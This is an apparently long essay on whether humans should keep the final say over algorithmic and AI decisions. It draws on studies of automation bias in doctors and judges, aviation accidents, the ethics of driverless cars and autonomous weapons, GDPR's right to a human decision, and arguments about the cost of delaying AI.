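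Better models have not closed the gap between doctors using AI and AI alone. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026), 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Those offered GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those barred from using AI, but worse plans than leading models wrote alone. The doctors often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. Some hardly used it, and those who used it averaged fewer than two exchanges per case.

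The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' failings, because it penalises plans for omitting any appropriate step, and doctors may not bother to write down routine follow-up. Wu and colleagues also found that the doctors would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI, if they had kept their own plans and added everything GPT-5.4 suggested. So the doctors knew things that GPT-5.4 had missed, but discarded too much of what it got right.

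### Automation bias

The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Real screening software errs much less often, and no patient depended on the answers, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it affects them in a clinic.

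Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ordinary ChatGPT-4o advice and scored 84.9 per cent. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 per cent, though they were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no group of untrained doctors for comparison, so it is unclear whether the course helped at all.

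An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem, which is the kind of error a hospital wants a human check to catch. In a small British study that the same review describes, breast-screening readers found 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39 per cent when they could see the AI's prompts.

The final say is hard to improve because ignoring good advice and following bad advice seem to call for opposite remedies. Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues adopted the program's correct answer 34 per cent of the time when they thought none of its sources supported it, and 77 per cent when they thought at least one did. But apparent support also made them much worse at resisting errors. When the program was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources looked irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23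 if a source seemed to support the program's answer. In the formula, persuasive sources reduce both r and c.

A reviewer's skill may also fade with disuse. Researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using it routinely. The endoscopists found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Differences between the patients in the two periods could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, though, doctors whom a law relies on to catch the software's mistakes will gradually get worse at catching them as they use it.

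### Judges who overrule an algorithm

The New York bail study compared judges with an algorithm they never saw. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in another American city who received an algorithm's recommendation and could reject it. Ninety per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Random overrides of an accurate algorithm add many errors. If the algorithm is right nine times in ten, about nine in ten of the recommendations a judge rejects at random will be correct.

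The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm and were also fairer. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to a striking recent event. Their results show that giving humans the final say can improve accuracy even where it usually reduces it. A court that recorded every override could in principle identify the judges who improve on the algorithm and let only them override it. It would need years of cases for each judge, and would have to explain the restriction to the others.

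Algorithmic recommendations can also influence judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the judge's risk of blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the algorithm's advice only if it favoured release. The person with the final say may therefore be weighing the risk of blame along with the facts of the case.

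### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such findings undermine most laws on human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green argues that people mostly cannot, and that the policies then cause harm themselves. Because an official will check each result, an agency can adopt a faulty system that the public would otherwise reject. When the system hurts someone, the vendor can blame the official, who can in turn blame the system.

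Time pressure makes this worse. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An official with two minutes per file can do little except agree with the system's recommendation.

The record of Michigan's benefits agency supports Green's argument, since 44 per cent of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong. The trials with doctors offer weaker support. Participants in Chanda and colleagues' trial caught a third of the program's errors, which is a useful share, and a weaker program would have left them more to catch. Green's argument is strongest for overworked officials reviewing scores that come without reasons.

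Critics of human-decision rules can use Green's evidence, but he does not share their conclusion. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm, show by experiment that the proposed oversight works, and submit both claims to public review. In many cases, this would rule out the algorithm. If a reviewer cannot catch a system's errors, the choice between removing the reviewer and removing the system depends on how good the system is.

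### Three lessons from aviation

Aviation has had longer than medicine to work out whether a person or a machine should prevail when they disagree. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both planes had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but at almost the same moment a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). They obeyed the controller. The DHL crew followed their TCAS instruction and also descended, and the planes collided. All 71 people died, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

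The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The two planes' systems had coordinated their instructions by exchanging data directly, so obeying one and ignoring the other was more dangerous than having no system. The German investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that TCAS allows for only one procedure after it gives an instruction, "and that is to follow". They criticised the ambiguity of international rules on this point. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they were harsher about the Swiss air traffic service, for failures in its training and safety management. The rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, so pilots still fly the plane but no longer have the final say over how to avoid a collision.

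Fighter pilots have accepted a system that takes control of the plane without waiting for their approval. Crashing a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot has blacked out in a tight turn or is concentrating on a target. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the plane's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots since 2014, including a student who had lost consciousness. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's laboratory, AFRL, puts the number at 12.

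A system that waited for the pilot's approval would have saved none of the pilots who had blacked out. The pilot can still override the software, so this is a may-override rule. It works well partly because the software acts only at the last instant, when hardly any pilot would have a reason to keep flying at the ground, so it has few chances to be wrong.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed after their flight-control software acted on bad information. The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it, until the planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

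In principle, both crews had the final say, because they could use a pair of switches to cut power to the motor that MCAS used. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening amid many confusing warnings. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to move the control surface back by hand, and they turned the power on again.

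The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with them, and the crew cut power to the motor and landed safely. So a human override prevented a crash once, when there was an extra person with attention to spare. Boeing's eventual repair made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could pull it up.

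### When is the final say worth its cost?

The side with worse information prevailed both at Überlingen and in the 737 MAX crashes, though the cases seem to support opposite conclusions about who should have the final say. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, and MCAS had no way to detect that its sensor had failed, while the pilots could look at other instruments. A reviewer is most useful when he has information that the machine lacks, as a doctor does after examining the patient or a judge does after noticing that a defendant is drunk. A clerk who reads the same form that the software processes usually has no such information.

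An AI's second opinion may not be independent even when it is designed to be. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, and found signs that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. People are also swayed by answers they have seen, which is a reason to record their judgment before they see the AI's. But this takes time, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study chose the final diagnosis and next steps better when the AI went first. A hospital may have to choose between better decisions on most days and a more independent check when the software fails.

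Choosing which cases a person sees also helps. Suppose the earlier machine, with 100 errors in 1,000 cases, can mark 200 cases as uncertain, and these contain 70 of the errors. If the same reviewer checks only those, he corrects about 21 errors and reverses about 9 of the 130 correct answers. Accuracy rises to about 91 per cent with no change in his skill, and he can spend five times as long on each file. The other 30 errors, however, would pass with no human check. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, similarly, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the software rated riskiest. This approach requires the machine to flag its uncertain cases accurately, and Wu and colleagues write that today's language models cannot do so reliably.

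In some of those cases, the second reader could be another machine. Wu and colleagues found that having one model review another's advice could reduce potential harm if the final reviewer was strong. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from one company reviewing their own work, probably because models from different companies make different mistakes. This weakens the case for a human reviewer when the only aim is to catch ordinary errors.

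Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't reflect the greater harm of severe errors. Suppose that one of the machine's 100 errors is a hundred times as harmful as each of the others, and that the reviewer has the same 30 per cent chance of catching it. On average he now prevents about 60 units of harm (30 from the ordinary errors and 30 from the severe one), which roughly equals the 60 he causes by reversing correct answers. If the worst error is any more harmful than that, giving him the final say is worthwhile even though it makes the system less accurate, as long as his own mistakes are ordinary and employing him costs little.

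But people are poor at watching for something that almost never happens, and the chance of catching the worst error may well be below 30 per cent. They also have to be able to recognise a severe failure when they see it. The pilots on the 737 MAX could feel the nose dropping, whereas a benefits official looking at a single false debt sees an ordinary letter. When the same fault affects thousands of files, approving them one by one is a poor way to find it. Somebody has to compare a random sample with the evidence and have the power to switch the system off. This applies the may-override rule to the whole system and avoids the 60 reversals. It still depends on people using that power, and Australian officials could have stopped Robodebt years before they did.

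## Is it wrong to require a human decision when a machine would save more lives?

Suppose a machine causes fewer deaths than people do, and human reviewers only make its decisions worse. Whether the law may still require a human decision is then a moral question. For driving, some philosophers think the answer is so clearly no that the law should eventually forbid people to drive.

### The case against human driving

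Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argued in 2017 that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. They also argued that once the cars are safer, it should be illegal for people to drive, because a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", needlessly putting others in danger as a drunk driver does now.

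Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to push legislators towards a ban on human driving. A pedestrian hit by someone who had switched off a car's self-driving system could sue the driver for negligence, and injured people could sue manufacturers for fitting a steering wheel at all. They also rejected the compromise of having a human supervise the car, because someone who has stopped watching the road needs at least two seconds to grasp what is happening and may need more than thirty.

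The moral argument is set out more fully by Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assume that driverless cars will one day be as easy to obtain as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve the same purposes equally well and put other people at less risk. The argument then runs:

1. If two ways of doing something are equally available, effective and costly, you must not choose the one that puts other people at significantly higher risk of death or injury.
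2. Driving yourself puts other people at significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. The driverless car serves your purposes just as well.
4. So you must not drive yourself.

Bhargava and Berkey defend the first premise by arguing that drunk driving is wrong because it puts others at extra risk when the driver could put up with the nuisance of taking a taxi or waiting. Riding in a driverless car would be less of a nuisance than either, so anyone who condemns drunk driving for this reason should also condemn sober driving once the four conditions hold. Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10 per cent increase in risk as significant.

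People who enjoy driving would lose a pleasure, as people do when they skip a last drink because they have to drive home. Bhargava and Berkey do not consider people who value control for other reasons, such as fear that society will come to depend on machines it cannot stop. That fear is about what happens when everyone gives up control, so it can't justify one driver's decision to put a pedestrian at risk.

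The four conditions do not all hold yet. Waymo's injury record suggests that its cars meet the last one on city streets, but nobody can buy a Waymo, and most places have no service. The first premise already implies, oddly, that a passenger in San Francisco who accepts Waymo's figures would be wrong to choose a human-driven taxi over a Waymo that costs the same and arrives as soon.

Bhargava and Berkey would eventually ban the sale of new ordinary cars for public roads, but would let people who cannot afford a replacement keep driving for a time. They compare the ban to compulsory vaccination, because in both cases the benefit grows faster than the number of people taking part. They cite an estimate that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles and 21,700 at 90 per cent, which is almost twenty times as many lives for nine times the share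 of vehicles.

Some opponents of compulsory vaccination say the state should not force people to take one risk to avoid another. Bhargava and Berkey reply that driverless cars only reduce a risk people already face. This is not always true, because a driverless car that drives into flood water exposes its passengers to a danger that a careful driver would have avoided.

### Risk to yourself and risk to other people

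The first premise covers only risks to others. It does not rule out riding a motorcycle when a car would be safer for the rider, or driving for fun on a race track. Adults may take risks with their own lives that they may not impose on strangers without their consent.

In medicine too, a patient who insists on a human doctor, knowing that software is more accurate, mostly endangers herself, unless her disease is infectious. A law against machine diagnosis imposes that risk on every patient. A right to refuse the machine is therefore much easier to defend than a rule that nobody may use it. In a benefits office, an official may insist on human judgment while the applicant bears the risk.

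### Killing and letting die

Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined people driving to save five others from a rising tide. In her view, they may drive past one person who also needs help, but they may not run over someone trapped on the road, even if the five will otherwise drown. By the same reasoning, a government that lets a machine kill 20 people cannot excuse those deaths on the grounds that it would otherwise have let 100 people die.

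This distinction has little force when a government chooses between human drivers and machines, because both kill people by accident. It matters more in medicine. A patient with an undiagnosed cancer dies of the cancer, whereas a patient who dies in a needless operation after a false alarm dies because of the treatment.

Even in medicine, though, banning a machine is more than letting people die, because it stops someone else from saving them. Suppose a swimmer sets out to rescue a drowning child and a lifeguard holds her back because she has no certificate. He may have been right, if she would probably have drowned as well, but he needs a good reason. A legislature that stops a hospital from using a more accurate program also needs one.

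Someone who still thinks the distinction matters can give extra weight to the deaths that machines cause. If each counts w times as much as a death under the present system, the machine is acceptable only when

w × m < h

where m and h are the rates of harm from machine and human decisions. If w is 2, the machine must cause less than half as much harm. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so on injuries its cars would pass for any w up to about 5.5. An infinite w would rule out every machine that ever kills anyone, but it would also rule out any vaccine with a rare fatal side effect. Part of the intuition may come from omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting to be worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. But people can be biased about a distinction that is still morally sound.

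### Deaths shifted from one person to another

If machines cut a city's road deaths from 100 to 20, some of the 20 people killed would have lived had humans kept driving. Their families could say that the city sacrificed their relatives to save strangers.

One reply is that nobody knew beforehand who would die. When the city admitted the machines, everyone's chance of being killed fell, including that of the 20, so each of them had a selfish reason to agree. But this reply works only if the risk falls for everyone, and Sparrow and Howard point out that it may not. A small number of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so a machine could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers.

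Sparrow and Howard describe two positions on when a government should allow driverless cars. If only the total number of deaths matters, it should allow them as soon as they are safer than the average driver. Someone influenced by Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, might wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard favour the first position on public health grounds, and expect that cars that meet the first standard will soon meet the stricter one anyway.

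The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because much of the danger to a careful driver comes from other people. In a hypothetical town with ten drivers, nine each pose 1 unit of risk to everyone else and the tenth, who is reckless, poses 11, for an average of 2. If machines that pose 1.5 units each replace them all, nine of the ten cars become more dangerous, but the total risk to a pedestrian falls from 20 units to 15, and the risk that a careful driver faces from the other cars falls from 19 to 13.5. Only the reckless driver faces more risk from others, up from 9 units to 13.5, because the other nine drivers were all careful. Careful drivers could still lose overall if they were now more likely to crash on an empty road.

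The complaint is harder to answer if machines are worse than people at noticing a particular group, such as people in wheelchairs. That group's deaths could then rise while total deaths fell, and its members would have had no selfish reason to agree. The study of Waymo's crashes by type found no category in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than people, which is reassuring, though it did not cover every such group. A city could require that no such group be worse off, which would delay some machines but not forbid them.

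### Who is responsible when a machine kills someone?

A machine that learns from experience may do things its makers could not predict. If it kills someone, the programmer can say she could not have known, and the user can say he did not make the decision. Blaming the machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and they developed the idea mainly in debates about weapons.

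Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, thinks the argument excuses people too easily. People who deploy an unpredictable machine know it will sometimes go wrong, even if they cannot tell when or how, so they can be held responsible for choosing to put others at risk. Someone can also take responsibility in advance for supervising the machine, whether or not anyone will deserve blame for a particular accident.

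Erich Riesen makes a more practical suggestion in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. Regulators would set a tolerance level, the failure rate they will accept. If they set it too high, they would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If the machine failed more often than the level allows, the manufacturer would be to blame, and if someone used it in conditions it was not built for, that person would be. The scheme would work for cars as well as weapons.

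Riesen also thinks blame should be spread among many people, because a hundred people with a little guilt are better off than one person with a great deal. This overlooks that blame also serves to make people careful. Riesen says that spreading blame cannot change how a machine behaves. But engineers may test the machine less carefully if they each bear only a little of the blame. Ben Green criticized human oversight because it let vendors and officials blame each other.

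Victims can receive compensation even when the organisation that pays did nothing wrong. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American soldier who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. The United States paid compensation although he had acted outside the chain of command. A law could similarly make manufacturers pay for every death their self-driving cars cause, without proof of carelessness. Sparrow and Howard expect manufacturers to end up carrying the insurance, since cars running the same software effectively have the same driver.

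Such a law would not satisfy a family that wants to see somebody punished. But in the city where deaths fall from 100 to 20, keeping human drivers so that there is more often a person to blame would mean 80 more deaths, which is a very large harm to accept for that reason.

### Is it undignified to be judged by a machine?

Dignity is a more serious concern when the state jails someone, refuses her asylum or accuses her of fraud than when a machine drives a car or reads a medical scan, because neither driving nor reading a scan involves judging a person's character. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who want to replace flawed humans with machines don't fully account for them.

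In the law review article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that a human decision can be humiliating too. An applicant for benefits may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. The example shows that people don't always find human attention more dignified, though choosing to talk to a chatbot is very different from being jailed by a machine's decision.

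A more precise complaint is that a machine treats someone as a member of a statistical group. Huq illustrates the problem with the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

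Huq sees no general objection to the owner's kind of evidence when a court is predicting something, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. The evidence is a problem when it is used to decide whether somebody has already done wrong. If it would be the same whether or not a person broke the law, obeying the law does not protect her from punishment, so the threat of punishment gives her no reason to obey. Australia's Robodebt scheme had this defect because its averages could lead to the same demand for payment whether a woman had reported every dollar or lied.

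Huq treats this mainly as a problem for the state, which wants to deter lawbreaking. That seems too narrow, because the honest woman also has good reason to resent an accusation that her honesty could not prevent. But she needs the government to look at her payslips, and software can do that. A human official who relied on the same annual average would treat her no better.

How closely the government should examine each person's case might depend on what is at stake. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations: how much the rule accounts for the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. On this view, a program that decides who goes to jail must meet a far stricter standard than one that schedules appointments.

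### Judges who could stand in the defendant's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) look for a defence of human judgment that does not weaken as machines improve, as most do. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be tried by a jury that includes that neighbour. In their view, a machine should not decide the case, however accurate it is, because it can never be a defendant.

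In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that judges who could be in the defendant's place are better able to show mercy. They think mercy is essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A program could shorten sentences for first offenders with young children, for example, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that this would only be a more lenient rule rather than mercy.

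Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that the ability of judge and judged to swap places is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, the fear of one day being tried may restrain a vindictive judge, but a machine without vindictive feelings might not need that restraint. This answers Brennan-Marquez and Henderson only if they value the ability to swap places for its results. If being judged by one's equals is part of what self-government means, better results would not make up for its loss.

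The ideal also fits some human courts badly. American immigration judges decide whether to deport people, but as citizens they cannot be deported themselves, so they cannot stand in the applicant's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could fairly answer that this is a fault in immigration courts. Their argument is more convincing for criminal juries, which are their main example. Anyone who accepts it should also accept that juries will convict some innocent people whom a more accurate machine would have acquitted.

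### The right to a human decision

European law already limits decisions by machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026) describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. People can also ask for human intervention, but Tech Policy Press notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of the human review. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

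The European Commission proposed loosening the article in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi 2026). A draft compromise among EU governments later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

American courts have imposed narrower limits. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could not use a computer-generated risk score as the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

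Huq thinks a general right to a human decision is a mistake. His first difficulty is to say what a machine decision is. People design the program, choose its data and maintain it, so a right to any human involvement at all would change nothing. To have an effect, the right must require a person to look at the individual case after the machine has dealt with it. Huq then considers the main reasons for wanting this:

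- Accuracy does not support the right, because on tasks that both can do, machines generally make fewer errors.
- Some people want to take part in decisions about them for its own sake. But the law rarely protects that wish, and even criminal defendants usually take part through a lawyer.
- Human judges are not clearly easier to understand than programs. Another program may explain a machine's decision better than an official can.
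- Machines may give governments and companies too much power over individuals. Huq shares this worry, but doubts that scattered individuals can correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one at a time.

Huq's introduction gives an example of the harm that preferring human judgment can do. Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, he writes, the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using it. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer bad pipes.

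Huq would still bar machines from decisions where there is too little data, where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the question is partly ethical. A program may estimate the chance that a defendant will flee, for example, but deciding how high a chance justifies jail takes moral judgment. Huq based these limits on what machines could do in 2020, before language models could write a reasoned opinion on an ethical question. If the limits are only technical, they will weaken as machines improve, which is what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted to avoid.

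Huq tentatively suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's common standards. It should also respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) quotes Huq's aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

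An essay in Psyche argues that individual appeals are not enough. Suppose a program marks exams, and the parents who complain are mostly wealthy ones whose children deserved their low grades. If human examiners give in to them, the appeals add errors. The essay therefore recommends that reviewers check the program's overall performance. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes combining such checks with an individual right to challenge decisions.

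A general check of the software at Michigan's unemployment agency would soon have exposed its false fraud findings. Until someone carried out that check, claimants whose wages the state was seizing also needed a person who could stop the seizures.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest case because killing is their purpose. A strictly autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement after launch. In 2019, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such machines "morally repugnant" and said international law should prohibit them.

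Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. A robot does not get tired, angry or vengeful. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until there is enough evidence that a man with a rifle is a fighter and not a frightened farmer. Riesen adds that armies could therefore require more certainty before a robot fires than before a soldier does, because losing a robot costs only money. If Arkin is right, civilians would die under a ban on these weapons who would otherwise have been spared.

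Leveringhaus doubts that dignity justifies a ban on autonomous weapons. The person who programs the weapon decides that it should attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects which ones. A mortar crew firing at enemy positions does not choose individual victims either, and NATO pilots over Kosovo bombed given coordinates from 15,000 feet without seeing whom they would hit. If those killings do not violate the victims' dignity, it is hard to see why the machine's selection would.

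Another objection, from Leveringhaus, is that a human soldier can refuse to shoot, whereas an autonomous weapon will always carry out its program. Soldiers have often spared enemies they were allowed to kill. Leveringhaus thinks losing that possibility is a real loss, but that saving enough lives could outweigh it, because enemy soldiers have no right to be spared in battle.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise another objection, which Dombrovszki describes and disputes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021). They imagine a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the laws of war but does not care that he is killing people. They argue that anyone who would object to sending him into battle should also object to sending a machine, which cannot care either. They accept, however, that autonomous weapons might be justified if the weapons made far fewer mistakes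 than soldiers do.

Dombrovszki accuses philosophers of a double standard. Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car can malfunction or be hacked, and it may have to "choose" between two lives without caring about either. Yet philosophers mostly ask how to program the cars and who should answer for accidents, while many want autonomous weapons banned. Sparrow has argued both that safe driverless cars would make human driving wrong and that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they kill. He bases the second claim partly on the view that most people already feel this disrespect strongly, and that shared feelings help determine what counts as respect. But a guest who should normally remove their shoes because the owners expect it need not do so when running in to put out a fire. Similarly, shared feelings about respect give some reason not to use autonomous weapons, but probably a weak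 one when using them would save lives.

A better reason to treat weapons and cars differently is that cars kill people by accident, while weapons are used to kill people on purpose. This explains why any weapon needs more justification than a car, but it doesn't show that a robot needs more than a human soldier, who also kills on purpose.

The difference in evidence is more important. In 2021, Dombrovszki wrote that the safety of both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons was a matter of speculation. Waymo's cars have since built up a long record on public roads, but autonomous weapons have no comparable record. A good record would also be harder to build up for weapons, because enemy fighters disguise themselves to avoid being identified, whereas pedestrians want cars to notice them. Leveringhaus finds it hard to see how a machine could ever reliably tell a fighter from a civilian. Arkin's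 argument therefore depends on an error rate that nobody has measured.

Safer weapons might also lead to more attacks. If a machine killed half as many civilians per attack but armies attacked three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent. Riesen replies that one could say the same of any technology that protects soldiers, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse in this respect. Huq nevertheless makes a possible exception for lethal drones, because requiring a person to take part may limit how often armies use them. Delay in deciding whether to kill may save lives, even though delay harms people waiting for a disability benefit.

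### Which objections rule machines out?

Only a few of these objections rule out machine decisions no matter how accurate the machine is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument rules them out in criminal trials. If being killed by a machine violates dignity at all, a strict view of dignity rules them out for killing in war, because on that view no number of lives saved can justify the violation. Neither argument is a reason to keep human drivers or to stop software from reading scans.

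Other objections, such as the difference between killing and letting die, the shifting of deaths to particular groups, and the loss of a soldier's power to refuse, raise the safety margin that a machine has to achieve. This margin can change the answer in medicine even when it makes no difference on the roads. In the trial with dermatologists, the program alone was wrong in 12.5 per cent of cases, and doctors who used it were wrong in 17.4 per cent. Someone who counted the machine's errors 1.4 times as heavily would keep the doctors, but Waymo's cars would still pass if their errors counted more than five times as heavily. The comparison is only an illustration, because the dermatologists were answering multiple-choice questions.

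Better rules can meet the remaining objections. Laws can close responsibility gaps by setting out who pays for harm and who must supervise the machine, while audits and quick appeals can address mistakes in individual cases. These rules have to be in force before the machine starts work. Until then, requiring a human decision may be the only protection people have, and it would be reasonable to keep that requirement for a while even if some people die as a result.

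## Do savings in single fields justify giving up human authority in general?

Someone can agree with Slotkin that machines should drive cars and still want people to run the courts, the army and the government. Other writers apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. They argue that if machines can save lives on the roads and in hospitals, then anything that slows AI down, including rules that keep humans in charge, leads to avoidable deaths.

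### From driverless cars to AI in general

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, he believes AI can fix many causes of death, such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He wrote that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder".

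Delaying a technology may lead to deaths, and anyone who causes the delay owes the public a good reason. But "murder" is the wrong word for it, because a legislator who delays a technology out of fear does not intend anyone's death.

A 2023 commentary in *Fortune* asked whether anybody was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Such a ban would presumably delay some medical uses too.

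Andreessen's claim is much harder to test than Slotkin's. Waymo's cars have an injury record, so a city can estimate what it loses by keeping them out. AI in general has no such record, and a government could slow down work on superintelligence without taking driverless cars off the road. A city can also withdraw a fleet of taxis that turns out to be dangerous, whereas in the worst outcomes people fear from superintelligence, nobody would be able to shut it down.

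### Bostrom's model of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about the dangers of AI, makes a far more careful case about the harm of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The idea is not new for him. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, includes the point that faster development is better for people now alive, because advanced technology might save them.

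The model counts only people who are alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence works as intended, he supposes that it will cure ageing, so that everyone dies at the rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching whenever

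(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

People shouldn't necessarily take a gamble just because it raises their life expectancy. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and that many might refuse even with a small bonus added.

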